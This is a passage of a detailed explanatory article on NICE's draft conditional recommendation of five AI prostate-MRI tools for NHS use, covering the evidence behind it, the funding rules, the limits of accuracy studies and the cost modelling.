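# NICE's conditional recommendation of five AI tools for prostate MRI: the evidence required and what follows from it

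## What NICE recommended in October 2026 and where the tools would be used

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. On 23 October 2026 it published draft guidance on seven artificial intelligence (AI) products that help radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, look for prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). NICE conditionally recommended five of them: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence (Pi) and QP-Prostate. The NHS can use these for two years while more evidence is gathered, and NICE will then decide whether they belong in routine care. NICE did not back the other two, hProstate and mdprostate, because they need more research, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed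 for NHS use* (2026).

The recommendation covers use of the five tools during the two years of evidence gathering, as Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026) and National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* (2026) both report. Hospitals would use the tools on patients' scans first, and NICE would judge the results afterwards. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) mistakenly described the tools as recommended "following" the two years.

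The guidance is also still a draft, open to comment and change. NICE selected the topic on 24 October 2025, began work on 19 January 2026 and published the scope of the assessment on 30 March. It provisionally planned a committee meeting on 15 July, a three-week consultation on the draft from 11 August, a second meeting on 16 September if needed, and final guidance on 12 November. The draft came out about ten weeks late, on 23 October, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. A three-week consultation starting that day would have closed on 13 November, the day after NICE had planned to publish the final guidance. Healthcare Today was still calling the document draft guidance on 2 December, which suggests that no final version had appeared by then.

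The list of five tools could still change because the guidance is a draft. According to NICE's draft guidance on AI for colonoscopy, the committee may meet again to consider comments, and then prepares a final draft. The final draft goes through a resolution process, in which interested parties can object to factual errors or breaches of procedure.

### From blood test to biopsy

Prostate cancer is the most commonly diagnosed cancer in England. NICE's scope, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), reports over 56,000 diagnoses and more than 10,000 deaths a year, and National Health Executive reported more than 58,000 new cases for 2023. Almost everyone diagnosed at the earliest stage lives for five years or more, compared with about 53% of people diagnosed at the latest stage.

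Someone with suspected prostate cancer usually sees a GP first. The GP offers a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that the prostate makes. Cancer tends to raise the level, but so do infection and harmless enlargement. Some GPs also feel the prostate through the rectum, though this is becoming less common. If the PSA level is high or the examination is abnormal, the GP refers the patient to a hospital, where those who could have radical treatment should get an MRI scan as the first investigation.

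The standard scan is multiparametric MRI, which combines images of the prostate's anatomy, images of how water moves through the tissue, and a series that follows an injection of contrast agent. Some centres skip the injection and do a shorter scan called biparametric MRI.

Usually one radiologist reads the images and scores them from 1 to 5, using the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS) or a Likert scale. A higher score means a stronger suspicion of clinically significant cancer. The hospital should offer a biopsy for a score of 3 or more. In a biopsy, a urologist or specialist nurse takes tissue samples with a needle, guided by the MRI findings. Patients with a score of 1 or 2 may still choose a biopsy after discussing its risks and benefits.

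A score of 3 is unclear, so the European Association of Urology suggests combining it with PSA density, which is the PSA level divided by the volume of the prostate, before deciding whether to offer a biopsy. If a biopsy finds no cancer despite a score of 3 or more, a team of specialists should discuss whether to repeat it. If it finds cancer, the grade under the microscope, the PSA level and the stage on imaging determine the patient's risk category. That category helps inform the choice between active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if it progresses, and immediate treatment such as surgery or radiotherapy.

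The AI tools are used at one point in this sequence, after the scan and before the radiologist completes the report. Their effects would mostly appear later, in who has a biopsy and what it finds.

### Measuring accuracy

Clinically significant prostate cancer is cancer of a grade or size likely to cause harm without treatment. Studies use different thresholds for this. Many include anything from grade group 2 upwards, on a five-step scale that pathologists derive from the older Gleason score, and some also consider the length of tumour in the sample. Two studies of the same scans can therefore report different accuracy figures.

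Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike a false alarm, it involves a real cancer, but the patient may go through biopsies, repeat tests and treatment with lasting complications for no benefit. Overdiagnosis also makes the survival figures above harder to interpret, because slow-growing tumours that would never have killed anyone raise the survival rate for early-stage disease.

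Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 people having a scan have clinically significant cancer. A reading with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity would flag 270 of them and miss 30. It would also clear 420 of the other 700 and flag 280, many of whom would have a biopsy they did not need. Flagging scans more readily would catch some of the 30 missed cancers but would also lead to more unnecessary biopsies.

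A sensitivity figure is also hard to interpret without knowing which cancers it covers. If the target is clinically significant cancer, a flagged low-grade tumour counts as a false positive and lowers specificity. If the target is any cancer, the same finding counts as a true positive and raises sensitivity, even though it may be a case of overdiagnosis.

### The pressure on radiology

Demand for prostate MRI has grown since the scan became a routine step before biopsy, and radiology departments are short of staff. NHS England's best-practice timetable allows nine days from GP referral for the MRI and any biopsy, and five more for the pathology result. Clinics that offer both in one visit have seven days instead of nine. A looser national target, the Faster Diagnosis Standard, allows 28 days from urgent referral to diagnosis. NHS trusts had to meet this target for 75% of patients from October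 2021, rising to 80% by March 2026.

Diagnosis of urological cancers has been slow. NICE cites Cancer Research UK's finding that, from October 2021 to June 2024, only 29% of urological referrals that ended in a cancer diagnosis reached it within 28 days. This figure is not directly comparable with the 75% target, which also counts people who are told they do not have cancer, and it includes bladder and kidney cancers as well as prostate cancer.

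Part of the delay arises because UK departments typically read prostate scans in the order they acquire them. Nobody can tell which scans are urgent until someone has looked, so a patient with an obvious tumour may wait behind several whose scans are clear. The laboratory work on that patient's biopsy, which is also slow, then starts later.

The accuracy of MRI reporting also depends on the radiologist's experience, particularly with borderline findings, and the NHS has too few radiologists who specialise in urology. Some clinicians may overstate the risk so that the patient gets a biopsy, because they are unsure whether it is safe to stop investigating. Centres differ in how they describe the position of a suspicious area, and an unclear description can lead a clinician to put the biopsy needle in the wrong place.

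A tool might improve quality but do little to reduce workload. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, the committee concluded that the products could improve accuracy and consistency, especially in settings without specialist expertise. A radiologist who reads the whole scan and then checks the software's findings may save no time. The Royal College of Radiologists warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, its response to a trial of AI in breast screening, that the tool would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The same caution seems reasonable for prostate scans until someone has measured reading times in ordinary NHS departments.

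### What the software does

All seven products outline the prostate on the images (segmentation), which also gives the volume needed to calculate PSA density. They then mark suspicious regions, classify the risk and generate a summary report. The images come from the hospital's picture archive, and the software runs on local machines or in the cloud, depending on the product.

NICE lists four ways a hospital might use the software. It could help the radiologist judge whether cancer is present, move the scans most likely to lead to a biopsy to the front of the queue, make reports more uniform, and take over routine measurement. NICE based these descriptions on public sources and on information from manufacturers and experts, and did not check them independently when it wrote the scope.

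The algorithms are fixed in clinical use, so the software does not learn from the scans it processes in a hospital. Manufacturers can release new versions, and results from an older version may not hold for a newer one. The radiologist makes the final reporting decision. Adrian Hayter, NICE's chief medical officer, told Healthcare Today that the tools would "support, not replace, radiologists".

The table lists each product's draft decision, maker, regulatory status and known NHS use. A CE mark shows that a device meets European Union requirements, and a UKCA mark shows that it meets British ones. Device classes rise with risk from I through IIa and IIb to III. The regulatory details are as of March 2026.

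| Product | Maker | Draft decision | Mark and class | NHS use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Siemens Healthineers | Two-year use | CE, IIb | Yes |
| DeepHealth Prostate | DeepHealth | Two-year use | CE, IIb (as Quantib Prostate) | Yes, through an outside reporting service |
| ProstatID | Bot Image | Two-year use | UKCA, IIb | None listed |
| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | Lucida Medical | Two-year use | CE, IIb | Yes, including a pilot at up to 15 hospitals |
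| QP-Prostate | Quibim | Two-year use | UKCA, IIa; CE, IIb | Yes, including a rollout at seven UK hospitals |
| hProstate | hevi AI | More research | CE, IIa | None listed |
| mdprostate | mediaire | More research | CE, IIb | None listed |

DeepHealth's product appears in the scope as Prostate Suite, Prostate Health and, in an earlier form, Quantib Prostate. In March 2026, Quantib Prostate had a CE mark, while a component named ProstateAI was still going through regulatory approval. Anyone comparing studies of the product needs to check which version the researchers tested.

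In March 2026 NICE counted three of the seven tools as in NHS use: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. That count may be too low. RAD Magazine's *HLH Imaging Group promises clear and consistent reporting in prostate MRI* describes a company that uses DeepHealth's software to read prostate scans remotely for NHS trusts, so patients can have their scans read with one of these tools even if their trust hasn't bought it.

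The largest planned NHS use on record is a pilot of Prostate Intelligence, which NHS England is funding at up to 15 hospitals, according to Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025). Health Tech World's *NHS to pilot AI giving same-day prostate cancer results* (2025) reported that the pilot would cover around 10,000 scans in Yorkshire, Manchester, the southwest and the east of England. Patients whom the software rates as high risk would go straight to a radiologist and could have a biopsy immediately. Patients would receive an all-clear the same day or a diagnosis the next day. This is the strongest form of using AI to order the queue, and it depends on the rest of the clinic keeping up with the software. Quibim, which makes QP-Prostate, announced that the tool's rollout at seven hospitals has support from the Small Business Research Initiative,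 a scheme that gives the NHS access to companies with mature technologies.

The products also differ in which patients and scans they suit. ProstatID is unsuitable for people who have metal hip replacements, have had a biopsy in the previous 8 to 12 weeks, or have recently taken certain hormone-blocking drugs. Prostate Intelligence requires scans that follow the PI-RADS imaging protocol and are taken at least six weeks after any biopsy. AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR accepts multiparametric scans but does not use the contrast series. Prostate cancer is most common in people in their early seventies, and metal hips are not rare at that age, so a hospital using ProstatID might have to exclude a noticeable share of its patients.

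### Uses outside the assessment

NICE assessed the tools only for people with suspected cancer that appears confined to the prostate, who are having their first diagnostic MRI and have never had a biopsy. The scan could take place in a specialist centre, a district general hospital or a community diagnostic centre. The comparison is with a qualified radiologist reading the same kind of scan without AI. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (Holmes, McCool and colleagues, 2026), the review protocol that NICE commissioned from the York Health Economics Consortium, also excludes AI that works without a healthcare professional. However, it allows reviewers to consider studies of AI reading alone if evidence on AI used with a professional is scarce.

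The assessment does not cover screening people without symptoms. Ministers decide on that separately, with advice from the UK National Screening Committee. The committee opened a 12-week public consultation on 28 November 2025 and planned to consider the responses at its March meeting, according to its *UK NSC consultation on prostate cancer screening closes* (2026). Accuracy figures from people with suspected cancer would not carry over directly to screening, because far fewer of those scanned would have the disease. If only 50 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example had clinically significant cancer, scans read with the same accuracy would identify 45 of them and wrongly flag 380 others.

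NICE also left out active surveillance and monitoring for recurrence after treatment. In both cases the patient already has a diagnosis, and earlier biopsies or treatment may have changed how the prostate looks on a scan. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 600 patients in which the software had an area under the curve of 81.3% for detecting clinically significant cancer. This measures how reliably a test ranks people with the disease above people without it, and 50% is no better than chance. The score was significantly lower for men on active surveillance. This is only one study of one program, but it gives hospitals good reason not to assume that a tool that works on first scans will work as well on follow-up scans.

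## What a conditional recommendation allows and does not allow

A conditional recommendation allows the NHS to use a technology as an option for a fixed period, and to pay for it from core NHS funding, while the company gathers more evidence. The rules for the prostate tools are in *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a chapter of NICE's HealthTech programme manual. A committee can conditionally recommend a technology that has "plausible potential" to meet the need described in the scope and to offer value for money, provided the NHS can manage the risks of using it before the evidence is complete.

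The committee has to list the uncertainties that new data should reduce. Each must be essential to NICE's later decision and, except in exceptional circumstances, possible to resolve within three years of publication. NICE set a two-year period for the prostate tools. During that time, the NHS should use a tool only if someone is generating the evidence described in NICE's evidence generation plan.

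"Plausible potential" is a much lower standard than the one NICE (2025) applies to routine use. There, committees usually compare a technology's extra cost with the extra health it produces, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. NICE generally considers a technology cost effective if each extra QALY costs less than £20,000, and it wants a stronger case as the cost rises towards £30,000 and beyond. In an early-use assessment, the economists can use simpler models and make larger assumptions, and the committee decides how far to rely on them.

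### NICE's other possible decisions

The table compares a conditional recommendation with the other decisions NICE can make.

| Decision | What NICE has concluded | How the NHS can pay | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use | There is enough evidence of benefit and value for money | Core NHS funding | No time limit |
| Conditional recommendation | The technology has plausible potential and the risks are manageable | Core NHS funding | Fixed evidence generation period |
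| More research | It is too uncertain whether the technology meets the need or offers value for money | Company, research or non-core NHS funding | No set period |
| Not recommended | The technology will not meet the need or offer value for money | The NHS should not use it | No set period |

NICE's draft decision on hProstate and mdprostate is a call for more research, often called a research-only recommendation. NICE's rule allows slightly more than that name suggests, because a hospital could also use the technology outside a study if the company paid or if the money came from an NHS source other than core funding.

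NICE has not rejected either product. A committee can reject a technology only if it concludes that the benefits are unlikely to appear in practice even with more evidence. Committees normally judge each product only on its own data, so a product can end up in the "more research" group because few people have studied it, even if it works as well as its competitors.

### Why NICE chose an early-use assessment

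NICE generally carries out an early-use assessment when the NHS makes little or no use of the products, evidence on all of them is limited, and they could meet a high unmet need. Regulatory approval is usually recent, in progress or expected soon.

In the scope, NICE gave three reasons for choosing this approach for prostate MRI. Use of the tools in the NHS is limited, they could address a high unmet need, and clinical experts had advised that there was little robust prospective evidence from the range of settings where UK hospitals would use them. Prospective studies enrol patients and follow them from then on, whereas many studies of imaging software reuse old scans.

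NICE counted three of the seven tools as already in use in the NHS, but that use was limited. If the tools had been established practice, NICE could have carried out an existing-use assessment, which helps the NHS choose between similar products it already buys.

The approach grew out of a pilot called early value assessment. Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI* reported that, in one of these assessments, NICE recommended four AI products for detecting fractures, also for two years. A NICE board paper from December 2024 described how the pilot would become part of a "lifecycle approach", in which NICE assesses products for early, routine or existing use. In July 2025, the HealthTech manual replaced the interim rules for early value assessment and combined three older programmes for diagnostics, medical technologies and interventional procedures.

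The board paper also described removing a remit to look for cost savings. NICE can now recommend a prostate tool that increases NHS spending, provided the benefits justify the cost.

### Regulatory approval and NICE's decision

A company needs a CE or UKCA mark to sell its software as a medical device in Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees this system. NICE decides separately whether the NHS should use the product and whether it is worth the money.

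A hospital cannot infer from a tool's CE mark that NICE supports its use. AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, Prostate Intelligence and mdprostate all have class IIb CE marks, but NICE conditionally recommended only the first two and asked for more research on mdprostate.

A NICE recommendation does not replace the mark either. NICE can assess a product before it has approval, and its fracture guidance said all four products could be used only with MHRA approval. This could matter for DeepHealth Prostate, because one of its components was still awaiting approval in March 2026. A trust buying the product should check that the mark covers the version on offer.

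NICE also does not develop guidance on uses outside a product's approved purpose. Within that purpose, it recommends only the uses it has assessed. A company may therefore be free to market its software for more uses than NICE has recommended.

The regulatory system may soon change. On 10 September 2026 the MHRA published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which contains 44 recommendations from a doctor-led commission for a future regulatory framework. The government has accepted all of them, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). Acceptance did not itself change any prostate tool's regulatory status, and regulatory approval remains separate from a NICE recommendation. If the new framework eventually requires companies to monitor their products more closely after sale, some of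 that work could overlap with the evidence NICE wants.

### Who pays, and whether hospitals have to buy

pharmaphorum reported that the NHS could use the five tools "with NHS funding". This matches NICE's rules, but it could give the impression that the recommendation comes with new money. Core NHS funding means the ordinary budgets from which the health service pays for care. A trust may spend part of its budget on one of the tools, but it receives no additional money for doing so. The companies are responsible for organising the funding for the evidence gathering.

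Hospitals do not have to buy the tools. NICE calls a conditionally recommended technology "an option", and no funding mandate applies to early-use guidance. The guidance does not bind clinicians either. In the fracture guidance, NICE expected healthcare professionals to take its recommendations "fully into account", but left them responsible for decisions about each patient.

One trust might therefore adopt a tool while a neighbouring trust does not, because their budgets, computer systems or radiologists' preferences differ. NICE noted in the scope that many radiology departments struggle to meet minimum IT requirements, so the hospitals with the weakest systems may find the tools hardest to adopt.

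NICE may change its recommendation, and the manual advises the NHS to take this into account when negotiating licence costs and contract length. A trust that signed a five-year licence could still be paying for three years after the evidence generation period ended. NICE also warned that bespoke software could tie a hospital to one supplier. Some companies may charge a single upfront fee and others a subscription. A short subscription is easier to leave, but the trust would still lose what it had spent on training staff and connecting the software to its image archive.

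If the NHS could not recover much of its spending after a change of recommendation, NICE's committee needs more confidence at the outset that the technology offers value for money.

### The funded route for AI that reads biopsy slides

NICE is assessing another group of prostate cancer tools under different rules. *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), NICE's scope for project ID6684, covers software that analyses digital images of biopsy tissue. The software must at least detect cancer, grade it and measure the tumour. A pathologist oversees the result, just as a specialist does with the MRI tools.

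This project is a technology appraisal, the type of assessment that NICE has long used for medicines. When NICE recommends something this way, regulations from 2013 normally require the NHS to make funding available within three months of the final guidance. NICE has a procedure for varying this requirement to account for the effect on NHS budgets.

Until recently, health technologies rarely had the funding guarantees that medicines have. In July 2025, NICE welcomed a government plan to extend them to selected devices, diagnostics and digital tools. NICE launched a national access programme for these technologies in February 2026, according to HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out* (2026). Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, compared the reforms with NICE's original task of ending the "postcode lottery" in access to medicines.

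The programme includes AI for pathology. Ministers have also referred AI for chest X-rays in suspected lung cancer, subject to further evidence, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme*. Software that reads medical scans can therefore, in principle, qualify for the funded route.

The difference could affect a single patient's care. If NICE recommends the pathology software, the NHS would have to fund its use on the patient's biopsy samples, but AI would have helped to read the MRI scan that led to the biopsy only if the local trust had chosen to buy a tool for this. This could change later, because NICE can use a technology appraisal when it reassesses the MRI tools.

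### Four difficult cases

A hospital that already uses Prostate Intelligence can continue. Hospitals were using the software before NICE drafted its guidance, so they did not need NICE's backing to start. Under the recommendation, the hospital could pay for it from core funding as long as the planned evidence gathering was under way. The recommendation does not support using the software on follow-up scans of patients under active surveillance, because the assessment covered only first diagnostic scans. Hospitals in the pilot that Digital Health described currently receive NHS England funding, but may have to pay for the software themselves when the pilot ends.

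A hospital using mdprostate could lawfully keep it because it has a CE mark, but under NICE's rules the hospital should not pay for it from core funding. The hospital could join a research study, ask the company to cover the cost or use non-core NHS money, and it would need to manage the clinical and financial risks. This case may be hypothetical, because NICE listed no NHS use of mdprostate in March 2026.

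The maker, mediaire, could comment on the draft guidance but might not be able to submit new studies. Under NICE's *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*, NICE accepts new evidence after it has drafted guidance only if the committee asks for it or NICE agrees in writing to consider it.

The recommendation does not cover using any of the five recommended tools to screen people without symptoms, because NICE excluded screening from the assessment. DeepHealth Prostate and ProstatID are intended for reading scans of adults with a family history of prostate cancer as well as those with suspected cancer, so their approved purpose might still include reading a scan of a healthy person whose father had the disease.

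People without symptoms can still fall within the recommendation. The UK does not recommend prostate cancer screening, but anyone aged 50 or over who has a prostate can ask a GP about a PSA test. If the result is high and the GP refers them for suspected cancer, the recommendation covers their first MRI scan.

The hardest case is a hospital that wants to use a conditionally recommended tool but will not collect data. NICE requires that the evidence in its plan "is being generated", which leaves unclear whether every hospital has to take part. Read strictly, this means a hospital that contributes nothing should not use the tool, but a looser reading would allow it if the company is collecting the evidence elsewhere. The looser reading fits better with the rest of the manual, which makes companies responsible for filling the evidence gaps and lets them choose suitable NHS sites. A hospital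 would still be wise to check the final guidance and evidence generation plan before relying on that reading.

The manual sets no penalty for a hospital that declines to collect data, but NICE can withdraw its recommendation of a tool if the company does not help generate evidence. Every hospital using that tool would then lose NICE's backing, including any that had collected data.

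## The evidence NICE had and why it was not enough

To conditionally recommend the five tools, NICE's committee had to find it plausible that they would help patients and be worth their cost. NICE asked the York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC), its external assessment group for this topic, to review the research and estimate the costs. YHEC completed its plan for the work on 26 March 2026.

Under the plan, which NICE published as a protocol, YHEC had to assess whether the tools work and whether they are a good use of NHS money. It also had to establish what evidence supports each of the four uses of the software listed in NICE's scope, and identify the main gaps in the evidence.

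### How YHEC planned the review

YHEC planned to search seven research databases and two clinical trial registers, and to consider evidence the companies submitted. It would accept randomised trials, diagnostic accuracy studies and non-randomised comparisons, as long as they were in English and dated 2020 or later. It would exclude studies with no comparison group, though it could relax this rule for some outcomes, such as how often the software fails. If it found nothing directly relevant, it could use studies of software other than the seven products.

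Early-use assessments are quick, and YHEC planned its methods accordingly. One reviewer would select the studies, and a second would check a tenth of the titles and abstracts. NICE does not require a formal risk-of-bias assessment (a structured check of each study for flaws that could distort its results) at this stage, so YHEC would instead discuss its concerns about the most important studies. It planned to summarise the findings in tables and text, without calculating a pooled accuracy figure for the tools.

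Companies had until 22 April 2026 to submit data, and YHEC did not guarantee that it would consider anything submitted after that. The draft guidance came out six months later, so it may not reflect some of the newest research.

### Many studies of AI, few of these products

YHEC's protocol includes a trial run of its search in MEDLINE, a large database of medical research. The results show that little of the research on AI and prostate MRI mentions the products NICE was assessing.

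| Search of titles, abstracts and keywords | Records found |
|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MRI and AI together | 1,764 |
| Names of six of the seven products | 7 |
| Those names, or prostate cancer together with a maker's name or "AI-Rad Companion" | 18 |
| Full search, limited to English-language records from 2020 onwards | 1,422 |

These counts probably miss some relevant papers, because researchers may name the software only in the body of an article or use a different name. Prostate Intelligence, for example, is usually called "Pi", which was not a search term. YHEC could have found such papers when it screened the results of the full search.

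Hundreds of papers describe algorithms that universities built and tested but hospitals cannot buy. This research makes it more believable that AI can find prostate cancer on MRI, but most of it supports the companies' products only indirectly, because it does not measure how well QP-Prostate or ProstatID finds cancer.

### Results for the five tools

The accounts of the draft guidance in Healthcare Today and Patient Safety Learning give no sensitivity or specificity figures for any of the five tools. Other reports describe studies of two of them, Prostate Intelligence and DeepHealth Prostate.

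The Prostate Intelligence study, PAIR-1, was a five-year collaboration between eight NHS trusts and Lucida Medical, which makes the software that was tested. The software performed as well as expert radiologists at detecting prostate cancer on MRI, according to Hospital Times' *AI matches radiologists in detecting prostate cancer in NHS-backed study*. Because the scans came from the NHS, the result is more relevant to NICE than a similar one from abroad. Independent confirmation would still be valuable, since Lucida Medical took part in the research and announced the results jointly with one of the trusts.

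A claim that software performs as well as radiologists also needs to define "as well as". To show that one test matches another, researchers usually decide beforehand how much worse the new test can be and still count as equivalent. If they allow a difference of ten percentage points, software can pass while missing noticeably more cancers than the radiologists did. To judge the claim, readers need to know that margin and the sensitivity and specificity of both the software and the radiologists.

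A bigger problem is that PAIR-1, as Hospital Times describes it, compared software against radiologists. NICE wanted to know whether radiologists do better with the software than without it. Under YHEC's protocol, studies of AI reading alone are only a fallback.

The accuracy of a radiologist using the software cannot be calculated from the accuracy of each alone, because it also depends on how much their errors overlap and which of the software's suggestions the radiologist accepts. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 people have clinically significant cancer. Suppose the radiologist and the software each miss 30 cancers and each wrongly flag 280 people. If they miss the same 30 cancers, the software adds nothing. If they miss different ones, the radiologist could in principle find all 300, but only by accepting every flag the software raises. If their false alarms didn't overlap either,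 accepting every flag could send as many as 560 people for unnecessary biopsies.

DeepHealth announced on 8 October 2026 that its software could help clinicians decide more confidently who may need a biopsy, particularly when MRI findings are unclear, according to Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026). The study was published in *European Radiology*. The announcement came more than five months after YHEC's deadline, although DeepHealth could have submitted the results in confidence before publication.

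Two weeks later, the radiologist Francesco Giganti discussed similar research in Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Clarity for PI-RADS 3 Assessments on Prostate MRI?* (2026). In that research, AI raised some borderline scores of 3 and lowered others, which could reduce unnecessary biopsies. Diagnostic Imaging's summary does not name the software, so the finding cannot be credited to DeepHealth or any of the other companies.

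Borderline scans are a sensible target because radiologists disagree most about them and a second opinion could change the decision. But the number of biopsies avoided doesn't show how many cancer diagnoses could be delayed. Suppose 100 people have a score of 3 and 20 of them have clinically significant cancer. If the software downgrades 50 people, including four with cancer, 46 could avoid a biopsy they did not need and four could have their diagnosis delayed. A clinician might reasonably accept that trade, especially if the four had regular PSA tests afterwards, but would need to know both numbers.

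A study at one American centre compares a radiologist alone, a radiologist with AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, and the software alone, which is the comparison NICE needs. It was still recruiting in March 2026, when NICE published its scope. The scope lists no ongoing study of ProstatID or QP-Prostate by name.

### Research on unnamed software

Two other recent studies report an area under the curve (AUC), which measures how reliably a program's scores rank people with the disease above people without it.

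*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that an AI model had an AUC of 89% for detecting prostate cancer in an international study. In this external validation, the researchers tested the model on data from outside the set used to develop it. In the 600-patient study that Hall described in December, the AUC was 81.3%. Hall does not identify the software in either study as one of the seven products, so both results are background to NICE's decision.

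The two figures also do not show which program is better. The first is for prostate cancer and the second is for clinically significant prostate cancer. The second study also included men on active surveillance, for whom the software did significantly worse. A different mix of patients could have changed either figure, even with the same software.

A hospital also needs to know how accurate the software is at the score the hospital chooses as the cut-off for suspicion, which an AUC doesn't measure. The same software could have 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity at a low cut-off, and 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity at a high one. Among the 1,000 people in the example, the low cut-off would miss 30 cancers and wrongly flag 280 people, while the high cut-off would miss 90 and wrongly flag 70. The AUC is the same in both cases because it summarises the software's performance across all possible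 cut-offs.

### Why good results on past scans are not enough

NICE chose an early-use assessment partly because robust prospective evidence was scarce. Researchers often test software on old scans because this is quicker and cheaper, and nobody's care depends on the software. Such studies can show that a program recognises cancer, but they can also make it look better than it would be in a clinic.

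One reason is that researchers often leave out images that are blurred, incomplete or distorted by metal. NICE's scope lists such problems as affecting the performance of several of the tools. Suppose 300 of 1,000 scans show cancer, and the software cannot process 100 scans, including 30 that show cancer. If it finds 243 of the remaining 270 cancers, its sensitivity in the study is 90%, but it has found only 81% of all the cancers. The radiologist would still read the 100 unprocessed scans, but without the software's help.

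Another problem is establishing which patients had cancer. The usual check is a biopsy, but many patients with a low MRI score never have one. If researchers count these patients as cancer-free, they leave out any cancers the original radiologist missed. A radiologist who found 270 of 300 cancers would appear to have found every one. If the software correctly flagged one of the 30 missed cancers, the researchers would record a false alarm. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by biopsying everyone or following patients for several years, but such studies are harder to run.

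Radiologists may also behave differently in a study. They know they are being tested and that their reading will not affect the patient, and they may see far more cancers than in a normal week. Experts told NICE that using the tools well takes practice, so a short study could underestimate the benefit. They also warned that radiologists might come to rely on the software too much and lose some of their own skill, which a short study would miss.

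Good average results can hide poor results for some patients. NICE warns in its scope that the tools may perform differently in groups that were under-represented in the data used to develop and test them. It names people from Black African or Caribbean backgrounds, people with a family history or genetic risk, people aged 40 or under, and people with unusual anatomy, previous pelvic treatment or a benign condition such as an enlarged prostate. NICE's *Equality and health inequality impact assessment* (2026) raises the same concern.

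The concern is especially serious for Black men, who are more likely to develop prostate cancer and tend to be diagnosed younger. A study may include too few Black patients to show how well the software works for them. If only 12 of them have cancer, missing one gives a sensitivity of 92% and missing three gives 75%, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Software updates also make older results less reliable, so NICE told reviewers to check whether evidence on earlier versions was still relevant. An update could improve the detection of small tumours but produce more false alarms on images from older scanners. Accuracy studies take years to plan, run and publish, so the version tested in a published paper is often not the one on sale.

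Even a perfect accuracy study would not show whether patients benefit. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that promising performance in spotting or ruling out abnormalities should not be confused with evidence of better outcomes for patients. He said NICE had combined its recommendation with further data collection because the evidence was still limited.

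Finding more cancers may not help patients, especially in prostate cancer, where many tumours grow slowly. Software that helps a radiologist find more cancers benefits those patients only if earlier treatment lets them live longer or better. Some would have done just as well with a later diagnosis, and a study that ends at the biopsy result cannot distinguish them from the patients who benefit.

### The cost model

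YHEC also had to estimate whether the tools were worth their price. It proposed a two-part model in its protocol. The first part is a decision tree covering one year, which follows patients through correct and incorrect results and repeat scans, and includes the time radiologists spend reading and reporting. The second part is a partitioned survival model covering the rest of the patients' lives. This kind of model typically divides patients at each point in time into those with stable cancer, those whose cancer has progressed and those who have died.

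The model includes costs to the NHS and to publicly funded social care. It discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, so a year of healthy life gained ten years from now counts as about 0.71 of a year today. This makes a prostate tool look less worthwhile, because the hospital pays for the software and biopsies now, while any extra years of life may come a decade or more later.

A simplified calculation with invented prices shows which numbers matter most. Suppose a tool costs £30 a scan, or £30,000 for 1,000 patients, and raises sensitivity from 90% to 93% and specificity from 60% to 65%. The radiologist then finds nine more significant cancers and wrongly flags 35 fewer people. If a biopsy costs £500, the hospital saves £17,500 by avoiding 35 biopsies and spends £4,500 on nine extra ones, so the net cost is £17,000. Leaving treatment costs aside, the tool would need to add 0.85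 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) across all 1,000 patients to meet NICE's threshold of £20,000 per QALY. If specificity did not improve, it would need to add about 1.7.

Overdiagnosis could reverse the result. If the tool also led to ten extra diagnoses of harmless cancer, and each patient lost a tenth of a QALY through worry and side effects, the total loss would be one QALY, more than the 0.85 the tool needed to gain. YHEC warned that it might not be able to include the detection and treatment of these clinically insignificant cancers in the model, in which case it would discuss the issue in words. Leaving them out of the model would make the tools look better value than they are if they increase overdiagnosis, and worse value if they reduce it.

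YHEC had also found few data on long-term outcomes, so it might have to try a range of assumptions about them. It doubted that it could quantify differences between hospital computer systems, or between the groups of patients whose scans the companies used to train their software. It planned to vary the model's inputs to see which had the most effect, but warned that one of these analyses might be inaccurate if too much information was missing.

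One of the scenarios it suggested compares experienced and inexperienced radiologists, which is relevant because the committee thought the tools had particular potential in settings without specialist expertise. Such hospitals may also pay more per scan if they do fewer scans and the licence has a fixed annual price. At a hypothetical £20,000 a year, a licence costs £10 a scan in a hospital that does 2,000 prostate scans a year and £50 in one that does 400.

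YHEC also planned to estimate what the NHS would lose if NICE later withdrew its support, including upfront payments, the time spent training radiologists and the cost of removing the software.

Healthcare Today and Patient Safety Learning do not report the model's results. Under NICE's rules, the committee must have thought the five tools could plausibly offer value for money, but this does not mean the model estimated any of them at below £20,000 per QALY.

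### Why five tools passed and two did not

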